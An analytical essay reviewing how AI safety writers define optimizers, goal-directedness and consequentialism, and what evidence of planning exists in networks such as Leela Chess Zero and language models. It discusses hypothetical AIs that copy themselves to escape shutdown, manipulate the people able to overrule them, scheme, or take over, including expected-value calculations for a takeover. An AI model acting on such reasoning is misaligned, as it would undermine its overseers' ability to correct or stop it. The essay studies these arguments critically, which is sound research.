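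All four accounts cover the chess program, but they don't all require it to play well. If it plays only far stronger opponents, its games don't tend towards a win, so on Flint's definition it isn't part of an optimizing system with winning as the target. It still searches for moves that score high, which is enough for Hubinger and colleagues to count it as an optimizer. Demski and Skalse each give it two labels because it compares imagined moves but plays real ones.

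Skalse's and Demski's distinctions classify natural selection differently, although Demski thought they were much the same. Natural selection fits Skalse's optimizer_2 better than his optimizer_1, because nobody has given it a formal problem to solve and it changes real populations in a consistent direction. Demski puts it firmly under selection, because it tries many variants and keeps some. Skalse distinguishes processes that change the world from those that only solve a problem, while Demski distinguishes processes that can try many candidates from those that get a single attempt. The two distinctions usually agree because trying many candidates is easy in a computer and hard in the world, but natural selection tries its variants in the world.

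Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their model of a base optimizer, but genetic fitness isn't represented in any organism or anywhere else, so a strict reading of their definition would exclude evolution. They wrote in a footnote that they didn't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Flint briefly refers to life on Earth as an optimizing system and describes an existential catastrophe as that system leaving its basin. Life's target configurations are harder to specify than a tree's, because the forms that do well keep changing as other species change.

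Humans are the most important case, because writers on AI risk use them as an example of what a dangerous AI might resemble. They clearly push their surroundings in certain directions, which is all Skalse and Flint require. Whether they are optimizers in the 2019 sense depends on whether Barnett is right about what happens in their heads.

### The 2021 literature review

In early 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the existing accounts of goal-directedness. They looked for ideas that kept coming up, in AI safety and elsewhere, and turned five of them into tests for any proposed definition.

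1. The space of goals must have limits. If any utility function can be a goal, Shah's twitching robot has one.
2. Goals should help to explain the system. The more goal-directed it is, the more someone should gain by predicting it from its goal instead of its mechanism. This comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a thing as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so improves predictions.
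3. The system should generalize, which means that it adapts when its environment changes. The three reviewers found nobody who disputed this, at least for a reasonably competent system.
4. It should be far-sighted. The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale over which it considers the effects of its actions.
5. Competence matters only in some ways. A system needs a minimum of ability, or nobody could tell what its goal was, but beyond that a goal-directed system need not be able to succeed. A poor chess player is trying to win just as a grandmaster is. What should increase with goal-directedness is efficiency, meaning how quickly or directly the system moves towards its goal.

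The fourth test, far-sightedness, comes almost entirely from AI safety. A psychologist can call a rat goal-directed when it presses a lever for food it will get a second later. The reviewers suggested that safety researchers add far-sightedness because the dangers they have in mind, such as deceptive alignment and the pursuit of convergent instrumental goals, depend on delayed effects.

The review also compared goal-directedness with optimization and couldn't treat either as a special case of the other. Researchers who define goal-directedness by internal structure usually assume that it involves a search, but Dennett applies his approach to thermostats, which don't search. Flint had classed goal-directed agents as optimizing systems. That is hard to reconcile with the fifth test, since a chess player who always loses has a goal but doesn't achieve it. Conversely, a program that finds the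 square root of 2 is an optimizing system but hardly passes the five tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the method. He would have looked for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If none existed, he wrote, that would be great news, because the arguments would be wrong. Shimi replied that proving that no definition works would be extremely hard. People who use the word seem to mean a cluster of similar things, so he preferred to make the cluster precise first and then see whether the arguments hold. His bet, as he called it, was that if they failed for the concept people seem to have in mind, they would probably fail in general. Kokotajlo thought that trying to find a concept on which the arguments work would be better evidence. Shah also said in his newsletter that he would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best.

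In a later post, Shimi explained why he had given up working backwards from the arguments. He had examined Omohundro's reasons for expecting an AI to improve itself and become more rational, and found only the assumption that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal, which was what he wanted to define. A commenter doubted that this method was so different from starting with intuitions, since someone who does that must still decide whether to use intuitions about people or about superintelligences. The commenter compared agency to democracy, a concept nobody expects to define formally, and suggested listing agency's traits and asking which lead to danger. Shimi conceded that his distinction between the methods had been feeling "shakier by the day".

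Kokotajlo still worried that a test based on intuition could exclude a definition that would serve the risk arguments well, and Shimi agreed that it shouldn't. But starting from intuition rather than from the risk arguments can still lead to a different definition. Ordinary intuitions don't require far-sightedness, as the rat shows. An AI that considers only the next minute, however, has little reason to acquire computers it would use next year, so anyone who starts from the argument about power will want the definition to include far-sightedness.

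## 2021 to 2026: what the argument for power-seeking AI needs from these words

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought people might build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less "agentic", a word he admitted was vague. In September 2021 he raised this idea with Yudkowsky in a series of written conversations. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated them. The published transcript started a long argument about what "consequentialism" means and how much of it a powerful AI must have.

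### Consequentialist work

Ngo's first example was an AI that proves theorems. He expected that it could become far better than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a program might do this by memorizing many shallow patterns of proof and searching through combinations of them, and that it could plausibly be superhuman without being agentic. But he thought science was different, because scientists form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is already a form of planning, since it involves looking for a set-up whose result will depend on which hypothesis is true.

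He also doubted that training could produce one skill without the other. A system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue cars, because the two tasks are so similar. Similarly, he thought, the methods that gradient descent finds for very hard tasks will be close to those for outwitting people. Ngo replied that humans may want power because they evolved in environments that rewarded seeking it, whereas evolution did very little to make them good at science. An AI trained on science might instead be strong at science and weak at seeking power.

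Ngo then asked where in a cat the consequentialism happens. The visual cortex recognizes a mouse without searching for a way to catch it, so he suggested that the consequentialism happens between the visual cortex and the part of the brain that moves the legs. Yudkowsky answered that the whole cat is a "baby consequentialist", since it ends up with the mouse even if the mouse starts somewhere else. When the cat misses, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and the adjusted parts later work together because they share this history, so no single part has to do the planning. Under Arbital's definitions, a cat that works only like this is a pseudoconsequentialist, so Yudkowsky was now using "consequentialist" more loosely.

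Yudkowsky stretched the word further with a mindless time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. He wanted to show that the danger comes from facts about the world, such as which actions lead to paperclips, and not from how a machine finds those actions. When a reader suggested keeping "consequentialist" for systems that do their own predicting and choosing, he replied that people should forget about consequentialists in that sense and think first about anything powerful at producing outcomes.

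The time machine is an optimizer_2 that neither searches nor forecasts, yet it would disable an off switch that nobody had ever used. So it is logically possible for a system to protect itself in a new way without forecasting. But a real machine has no access to the future, so it can find such an action only by forecasting its effects, trying it out, or carrying over a habit from similar situations. The details that Yudkowsky set aside therefore still determine which dangerous actions a real machine will find.

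### The planner with an imaginary problem

Ngo next described a planning system that takes a situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. Given an imaginary situation, the system writes a plan that would work if the situation were real, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Ngo later said that such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because a consequentialist also uses the reasoning to choose its own actions.

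Yudkowsky had already compared a non-consequentialist planner to "nonwet water", because he thought the consequentialism was in "the work you're trying to do". But he accepted that Ngo's system was a coherent thing to build, and said it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He worried that training might not produce it, just as natural selection for reproduction didn't produce creatures that care only about reproduction. He also worried that a plan that would kill its users in the imaginary situation might kill them in the real one, and that someone could give the planner the real world as its situation, perhaps with one more line of code.

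These are good reasons to be careful with such a planner, but as with the oracle that planned a bridge, none is a reason for the planner itself to seek power. Ngo's distinction therefore still holds.

Ngo also hoped that training could make a system spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs tiny machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, he said, it would have to think about killing them so little that it never completed the thought.

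### "Confusingly pervasive" consequentialism

A few months later, Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain what Yudkowsky had meant through a partly fictional conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all the plans that would cure cancer. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan that ignores them is simpler. This is true even if nobody chooses a plan or carries one out. Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from how hard it is to search for a good plan, not from the AI that makes the decision.

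Suppose people care about 20 yes-or-no features of the result, such as whether the air stays breathable. If a coin toss decided each feature for each working plan, only about one plan in a million would get all 20 right. But a plan that consists of ordinary laboratory work keeps the air breathable without anyone having to specify it. How many working plans are harmful depends on how much of the world they have to change. An oracle's suggestion also depends on which plans it considers first, which a list of all possible plans doesn't show.

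Soares gave a better argument in the comments. A full plan for a long piece of research would have to include what to do after every possible result. If each experiment has two possible results, a series of 30 experiments can turn out in more than a billion ways. A plan short enough to write down must therefore include something that looks at the results and decides what to do next. If that is another AI, people still have to make it safe, even if they call the first one an oracle. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might not need this, since a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

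Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list, preserved on Raemon's page, runs from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it is plainly wrong about chess, because programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo was willing to accept the argument for taking over the galaxy, but he wanted to know why it would hold for curing cancer when it fails for chess.

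One reader suggested that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Chess is both, and proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should be at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Other readers argued about the word. One thought that "consequentialism" suggested the moral theory, with all the objections philosophers have raised to it. Raemon explained that a consequentialist here was something that thinks, predicts, plans and, if possible, acts to bring about particular consequences. The reader replied that most alignment researchers already think about such systems without calling them consequentialists, and preferred "goal-directed". The post's title now has "goal directedness", though its older web address still has "consequentialism". Ngo could accept Raemon's description in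 full and still disagree about whether curing cancer requires a system that fits it.

### Consequentialists as collectors of resources

David Udell offered a more definite reconstruction in *Consequentialists*. He takes Yudkowsky's consequentialist to be a physical thing that steadily accumulates resources. It needs a set of reflexes that work together to take resources in, and an inventory to keep them in. An animal with one reflex to put food in its mouth and another to spit out whatever is in it will starve. An animal whose reflexes all help it get calories, and give calories about the same weight, will do well even if it never makes a plan.

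Udell uses this to explain why a rock isn't a consequentialist, even though someone can always invent a utility function that it maximizes. A rock doesn't use a hundred-dollar bill placed on it, and anyone can take the bill away. Only a very strange utility function, such as one that values each step in "the dance of being an ordinary rock", fits this behaviour. Udell therefore gives more weight to simple utility functions, much as Yudkowsky's message-length test does. He also thinks the main benefit of coherence is efficiency in ordinary life, not protection from people who might run a money pump. For example, a cat that wastes no effort can chase a mouse for longer.

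This definition makes seeking resources part of being a consequentialist, so that link needs no separate argument. But it also makes it harder to show that a useful AI will be a consequentialist. A chess program that plays brilliantly but keeps nothing between games doesn't qualify, and neither does the two-line rule in the corridor. A squirrel that hides nuts does qualify, at least slightly, but it isn't dangerous to people, so the danger must also depend on which resources a system can collect and how flexibly it collects them.

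### The argument in numbered premises

Other definitions also make one step of the argument for power-seeking easier and another harder. Here is a short version of the argument.

1. People will build AI systems that succeed at hard tasks in the world.
2. A system that succeeds at such tasks is an optimizer.
3. More power would help an optimizer to achieve almost any goal it might have.
4. An optimizer does whatever would help it to achieve its goal.
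5. So people will build AI systems that seek power.

An argument for catastrophe needs further premises, such as that people will fail to stop these systems. Thorstad's distinction between goal realization and goal pursuit falls between premises 3 and 4. The table shows what happens when "optimizer" keeps one meaning throughout.

| Meaning of "optimizer" | Do systems that succeed at hard tasks have to be one? | Would power help with almost any goal it might have? | Does it do whatever would help? |
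|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer_1 | Plausibly, or they contain one | No, since many of its objectives aren't about the world | No |
| Optimizer_2 | Yes, almost by definition, if they act for themselves | Often | No, since it may only follow rules |
| Planner that uses forecasts | Plausibly, if the tasks are new and varied | Yes, if its goals reach far enough ahead | Only if it forecasts the benefit and nothing else it cares about outweighs it |
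| Maximizer of a fixed utility function | Nobody has shown this | Yes for many functions, but not for one like the twitching robot's | Yes, if it considers the option and the option is the best overall |

Suppose a firm has an AI that runs its deliveries for three years. The AI could copy itself to computers outside the firm, and then the owner could no longer switch it off.

If "optimizer" means optimizer_1, the AI very probably contains one, because planning good routes involves search. But the objective of that search is to find short routes. Copying the AI to another computer doesn't make any route shorter, and the search wouldn't include that option anyway. Skalse found this gap in Bostrom's passage on tool AI.

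If it means optimizer_2, then premise 2 needs almost no argument. An AI that keeps parcels arriving on time through strikes, snow and roadworks is pushing the world in a direction. More power might well help it, just as a spare battery would help a thermostat keep a house at 19 degrees during a power cut, but a thermostat doesn't fetch a battery. The definition doesn't imply that the AI would copy itself, unless it had learned to do so from situations like this one.

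A maximizer of a fixed utility function is at the other extreme. If the function counts parcels delivered over the next century, and a copy would raise the expected number, the AI will make the copy unless it has an even better option. Here the unsupported premise is premise 2. The firm's success shows that the AI gets parcels delivered, but it could do that by choosing actions in many different ways. The coherence arguments were supposed to provide the missing support, but they don't do so without extra assumptions.

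So people can make each step of the argument look convincing by changing what "optimizer" means between steps. They call an AI an "optimizer" because it succeeds, which shows only that it is an optimizer_2, and then predict its behaviour as if it maximized a fixed utility function. "Goal-directed" and "consequentialist" allow the same shift, especially when one writer uses them for cats and another for ideal expected utility maximizers.

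The argument is strongest when applied to a planner that uses forecasts, because every premise can then be plausible at once. Shah (2022), summarizing Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo in his newsletter, took Yudkowsky to claim that consequentialist planning is the simplest way to get plans that change the world on a large scale, and so the way people will find first. This is a prediction about technology, and Ngo had reasons to doubt it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several famous challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need. But the prediction is reasonable for tasks in which new obstacles keep arising.

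This version needs two added conditions. The planner's preferences must be about states of the world far enough ahead for power to be useful, and nothing else it cares about can outweigh the benefit of getting power. Most of the later debate is about these conditions.

### Preferences about something other than the future

Steven Byrnes took up the first addition in late 2021. He used "consequentialism" to mean having preferences about future states of the world, and pointed out that people have other kinds of preference too. Someone who pays a taxi to drive them in a circle has wasted their money if only the final location matters, but not if they wanted the ride. Byrnes thought that a capable AI would need some preferences about future states to get much done, but that it could also have others, such as a preference for plans in which people remain in control the whole time. The delivery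 AI would then reject the copy because of what making it involves, even though it expects that the copy would lead to more parcels arriving.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, developed a similar idea in a 2025 essay. He calls a motivation non-consequentialist if it is about the properties of an action and not about its results. Suppose a man can either lie once now or be honest now and end up telling five lies later. He would lie now if he wanted to minimize the number of lies, but if he just refuses to lie, he will be honest now and break his rule later. Carlsmith thinks AI should follow instructions in the second way. It would check whether the action in front of it follows the instructions, and would let people shut it down even though it couldn't follow instructions afterward.

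The delivery AI can still make long-term plans. If its owner tells it to increase profits over three years, it will forecast and plan towards that. But it does so because following the instruction requires it, and it has no separate wish for the profits. If the owner cancels the instruction in the second year, the AI has no reason to carry on.

Carlsmith doesn't think this solves the problem. An AI that won't lie may find a way to take control without technically lying, which writers on AI safety call the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbour". He also worries about how strong such a motivation should be. If it is too weak, the benefits of power will sometimes outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking the rule. These are difficulties in building a safe planner, so knowing that a system is a planner isn't enough to tell whether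 people can overcome them.

Carlsmith's proposal may also tolerate more mistakes than an attempt to give AI the right long-term goals. He compares recognizing pictures of cats with producing the most cat-like picture possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat will still recognize nearly all ordinary cats, but the picture that scores highest on that concept may look nothing like a cat. He argues that an AI that only has to recognize and reject forbidden actions is more like the program that recognizes cats. That is plausible for ordinary choices, but a powerful planner looking for a way around the rule will tend to find the cases where its concept of a forbidden action is wrong.

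### Weak and messy goals

Another objection, which Katja Grace made in 2022, is that capable AI may pursue goals, but not consistently enough for the argument. She thought that economic pressure, training and coherence might each favour something people could call goal-directedness, but that it need not be the kind that makes a system try to control everything. Like a person doing the same job, an AI might be very good at making a supermarket chain profitable without having any tendency to rearrange the universe for the sake of the chain's profits. The pressures that make premise 2 plausible may therefore select for a weaker property than premise 4 requires.

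Given this objection, someone who predicts a takeover has to explain why the AI's goal would extend that far, and can't just point out that businesses want AI that gets results. But the objection doesn't show that weaker goals are safe, since people who run supermarket chains sometimes bribe officials and crush their competitors.

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith drew a related distinction between "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system keeps its goal separate from its general machinery for achieving goals, so training could replace the goal without changing the machinery. A messy system pursues goals through a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in between, since they can work out how to do an unfamiliar task but also do things without deciding to, such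 as taking a biscuit as they pass the jar.

He imagines two men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys every part of the work. Although they are equally intelligent and fit, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down and distract him. Similarly, if AI is as messy as Bob, a system that behaves well in training only as a strategy for getting power later may do worse in training than one that simply likes its tasks. Training may then favour the system that likes its tasks.

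Carlsmith also notes that messiness has advantages. A bond trader with the right habits will often beat one who reasons about every trade, but the same habits may fail in another market. Habits are therefore more useful when a task is familiar and speed matters, and explicit planning becomes more useful as tasks vary more. He thinks arguments about instrumental convergence require a system that reasons fairly well about means and ends, and that confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways the whole discussion could be misguided. But he doesn't think messiness refutes these arguments, since humans are messy and some seek a great deal of power.

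Soares doesn't think the danger depends on cleanness either. He expects that, by default, the first artificial minds will be a mess of parts without any separate goal, and that what they end up doing will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He expects an AI to behave as if it had one particular goal only much later, when it is far more intelligent than people. He has explained that when he talks about pointing an AI at a goal, he doesn't mean that any practical AI will have a "goal slot" into which engineers only need to put the right goal.

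A discussion of this view used the example of an AI that wants to make water and discovers two kinds, ordinary and heavy. If different parts of the AI favour different kinds, they may keep undoing each other's work. They could agree to put 90% of the resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water, or one part could defeat the other. Either way, the AI would become more consistent, though nobody could have worked out its final goal from the conflicting parts it started with. One reader doubted that an AI has to become more consistent, because humans stay uncertain about what they want even after thinking about it for a long time.

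Grace and Soares therefore disagree mainly about what happens to a messy system as it becomes more capable. Even on Soares's view, there is a period when AI is powerful but still messy. An argument about that period has to rely on how such a system will behave in particular situations, rather than assume a fixed utility function.

### Steering and wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares used plainer words in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write about AI "steering" the world, and say an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it has feelings. This avoids arguments about whether machines have desires. It also brings the vocabulary close to optimizer_2 again. A chess program wants to win in this sense, but it doesn't steer what happens to its power supply. The claim that another AI would do so is a separate one, about how that AI behaves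 in new situations.

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, the book argues that an AI will have a huge mix of complicated preferences, and that at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. This argument is weaker if the AI has fewer preferences. If each had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one open-ended preference would be 92% with 50 preferences but only 14% with three. Carlsmith objects that the book doesn't give strong grounds for expecting so many different preferences. An AI might, for example, end up caring only about some strange version of reward.

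His more important objection is that an AI can have some reason to take over without choosing to. He says the choice depends on how satisfied the AI is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes the risk of failing, and how averse it is to the methods it would have to use.

Suppose the delivery AI values its best peaceful option at 80, a successful takeover of the firm at 100 and a failed one at 0. A takeover with a 60% chance of success is worth 60, so the AI won't try it, but one with a 90% chance is worth 90, so it will. If the AI dislikes the deception involved, and this takes 15 off the value, the takeover with a 90% chance is worth 75 and the AI won't try it. At 99%, the takeover is worth 84 even with the deduction, so the AI will try it. The AI will also try a takeover with a 90% chance if it has a method that involves no deception,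 because the deduction then doesn't apply.

The example supports both sides to some extent. Carlsmith is right that an open-ended preference isn't enough, particularly for AI that people can still restrain. But as an AI becomes more powerful, it has more ways to gain power and each is more likely to succeed, so a weak preference for power may be enough. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the AI is already so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it. Whether any AI will be in that position depends on security and capability, not on how "wanting" is defined.

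People may also give AI long-term goals deliberately. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously than the accidental one, because businesses will want AI that works towards results years ahead. He adds that a firm wanting good results in three years has no obvious use for an AI whose goals extend to all future galaxies.

### Does power-seeking require coherence?

Some philosophers have asked how much of the argument still holds if the AI isn't a perfect maximizer. The simplest cases suggest that instrumental reasons don't require much coherence. The person in the earlier example prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. No utility function fits these preferences, but if every drink costs money, the person has a reason to carry some. Similarly, an AI with inconsistent preferences could have a reason to stay switched on if it can't satisfy any of them while off. It may also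 waste whatever power it gets, so incoherence can make it less effective without making it harmless.

Precise results about power usually assume much more. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) first defines a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is close to maximizing some objective. He says this isn't enough for his calculations and adds the axioms of expected utility theory, so his argument doesn't apply to an agent with the preferential gaps that Thornley proposes. Clark also assumes that the agent's goal is "settled", so that the agent is sure of the goal and of its ability to pursue it, and sees no benefit in letting people correct it.

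Given these assumptions, he argues that even a kind goal gives an agent a reason to weaken human control. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the total welfare of eight billion people, and 800 of them can overrule it. Killing everyone would defeat its goal. But if everyone's welfare counts equally, manipulating the 800 could reduce the total by at most one ten-millionth, even if it ruined their lives. If this removed a one-in-a-million chance that they would stop the AI from achieving anything, the expected gain would be at least ten times the loss. An AI that expected the 800 to catch its mistakes would have a reason to leave them alone, and this reason wouldn't shrink as the population grew.

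Coherence doesn't guarantee a strong tendency to seek power either. Clark reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found that the agent would have some bias towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards choices that leave it more choices later. But he concluded that we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. Clark replies that his own argument doesn't use random desires. He argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, being switched off too early makes the agent less likely to achieve it. He concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it isn't a prediction of what the agent will do.

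Tarsney's conclusion was also mixed. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argued that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Money gives more power to someone who wants to buy things, while a medical licence gives more to someone who wants to practise medicine. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, since that would help with either goal. So in these philosophical results, as in Carlsmith's takeover example, the AI's circumstances matter at least as much as its coherence.

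### What careful wording changes

Someone who predicts that the delivery AI will copy itself needs evidence for three claims beyond its being an "optimizer": that its forecasts cover the off switch and computers outside the firm, that it prefers some results far enough ahead for a copy to help bring them about, and that nothing else it cares about, such as obeying the owner, outweighs the benefit of copying itself. Three years of punctual deliveries are weak evidence for any of these claims. A test in which the AI learns that the owner will replace it next week, and has a chance to prevent this, would be more informative.

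Arguments that AI is safe require the same care. An AI that is a mess of habits might still seek power, as messy people do. An agent that has no utility function because it has preferential gaps can still want money. And even if an AI only writes plans and has no aim of its own, a person can carry out a harmful plan it has written.

The choice of words also doesn't affect what people will build. If businesses get the best results from AI that plans years ahead with few restrictions, they will have a reason to make it, whether they call it a consequentialist, an agent or something else. Yudkowsky's prediction that training for hard tasks will also produce the ability to outwit people doesn't depend on the words either. It is a claim about what gradient descent finds, so Ngo could accept every definition in this debate and still doubt it.

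## 2022 to 2026: whether the words fit language models

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about advanced AI in general, but within a year or two most of the systems people worried about were language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To write something, a program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

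It is hard to say whether a language model is an optimizer. Gradient descent produces it, but a product of optimization need not optimize anything, as the bottle cap shows. Training on text rewards accurate predictions, regardless of what those predictions cause. But much of the text comes from people trying to achieve things, so to predict a general's letters well, a model has to track what the general wants. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to finish tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. That training rewards results, like the training that would bring the cart to its mark, so a description that suited the models of 2022 may not suit later ones.

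### Characters and remembered answers

In the LessWrong essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus suggested thinking of a model trained on text as a simulator of characters. The same model can continue a villain's monologue or a saint's diary. Janus thought the villain's plans belong to the character and not to the model, much as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their goals. If a chess game between beginners is likely to contain blunders, a good predictor shown its first ten moves will continue it with blunders. It will do so even if it could predict a grandmaster's moves in another game.

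On this view, what "the model" wants may have no single answer. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that simulates a skilled planner still has to produce the plan, as Arbital had argued about imitators, and someone may carry it out. The view also describes a model less well once reinforcement learning has made one character, such as an assistant that finishes its tasks, appear almost every time.

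Later in 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two kinds of optimization by when the computation happens. Direct optimization searches for an answer to the problem at hand, as a route planner does. Amortized optimization learns from many examples how to get from a problem to its answer, then reuses what it learned. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps per route, while a network takes a million steps to train and then 10 per route. After about 1,010 routes, the network has used fewer steps in total. But if a bridge closes, the planner needs only a new map, whereas the network may keep producing routes over the bridge until someone retrains it.

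Millidge classed language models as amortized. An amortized system that acts in the world resembles Arbital's pseudoconsequentialist, which repeats what worked without forecasting. One sign of direct optimization is that answers improve when the system has more time per problem. By that sign, recent models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer are no longer purely amortized.

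### A learning algorithm inside the network

If a prompt contains "2 → 4, 5 → 10, 7 →", a language model may well continue with 14, even though its parameters haven't changed since training. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this by running something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The paper linked this process to the term "mesa-optimization".

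Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested the idea on networks that they had trained only to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. In the simplest case, a number $\Phi$ turns each item $s$ into the next, and the network has to find $\Phi$ from the items so far. The hypothesis is that it reduces this error:

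$$L(\Phi) = \sum \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{next}} - \Phi s)^2$$

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-\Phi)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4-2\Phi)^2$, and its slope is $5\Phi - 10$. Starting from $\Phi = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction for the item after 4 goes from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the right answer, 8.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, can carry out one step of gradient descent. Their construction needs each position to hold both an item and the one before it, so they checked whether trained networks bring neighbouring items together. They used a probe, a simple formula for reading information from a network's activations, the numbers inside it while it runs. After the first layer, the probe could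 recover the previous item almost perfectly. They concluded that gradient-based learning explains in-context learning at least in the settings they studied.

This makes the network an optimizer_1. It searches for the value of $\Phi$ that best fits numbers already in the prompt, and what people will do with the prediction plays no part in the search. If this mesa-optimizer had the wrong objective, it would fit the sequence badly. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised learning tasks in this way, but listed the other objectives they can support as a key unknown. Someone who concludes from "transformers are mesa-optimizers" that transformers will seek power makes the same jump that Skalse found in Bostrom's passage on tool AI.

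### Planning in Sokoban and chess

Evidence of planning bears more directly on the argument about power. The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training. They would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

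For each square, their probes could predict from the network's activations whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Drawn on the board, these predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the paths change as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network started with a short route that couldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. It extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. By altering the activations that held a plan, the researchers could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one.

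Within Sokoban, this network is an optimizer_2 and a consequentialist in Arbital's sense, and very probably an optimizer_1 as well. It also shows that "model-free" describes a training method and guarantees nothing about the result, so a van trained without a model might still have learned to work out where a road goes. The network's plans are about boxes, though, and don't include an off switch.

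Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network without the search program. In difficult positions, the squares where pieces would land two moves later had an unusually large influence on the move the network chose. The study looked at only one line of play at a time, so it didn't show that the network compares several, as "search" requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

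This makes Millidge's division less clear. Developers train Leela's network to predict which moves a search will favour, which is a standard example of amortization, but the network itself learned to look ahead.

Finding look-ahead in a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the chess network Leela would choose if it stopped computing after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, and later layers replaced it. Look-ahead was working normally in the 8,648 such positions they collected. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted the choice towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to counter this shift, the network chose the right move in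 71.7% of the positions.

The network can compute the winning move and then not play it. Someone who found the look-ahead and called the network an optimizer would predict many of its moves correctly but would be wrong in these cases. For an argument about power, it matters both whether a system plans and whether that planning controls its actions.

### Rhymes and articles

The evidence from language models is weaker and more varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that activity representing "rabbit" was present before the model began the second line. When they changed that activity, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Researchers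 at Anthropic had guessed instead that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. A model plans only if, first, it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word and, second, the same representation causes it to write earlier words that lead up to that word. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so it meets only the first condition. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an", and it can choose correctly only if "accountant" influences the choice.

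Hanna and Ameisen tested models of different sizes from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right. When they switched off the activity that represented "accountant" and similar words, the models did worse on the sentences that needed "an". The larger models also completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but rarely chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

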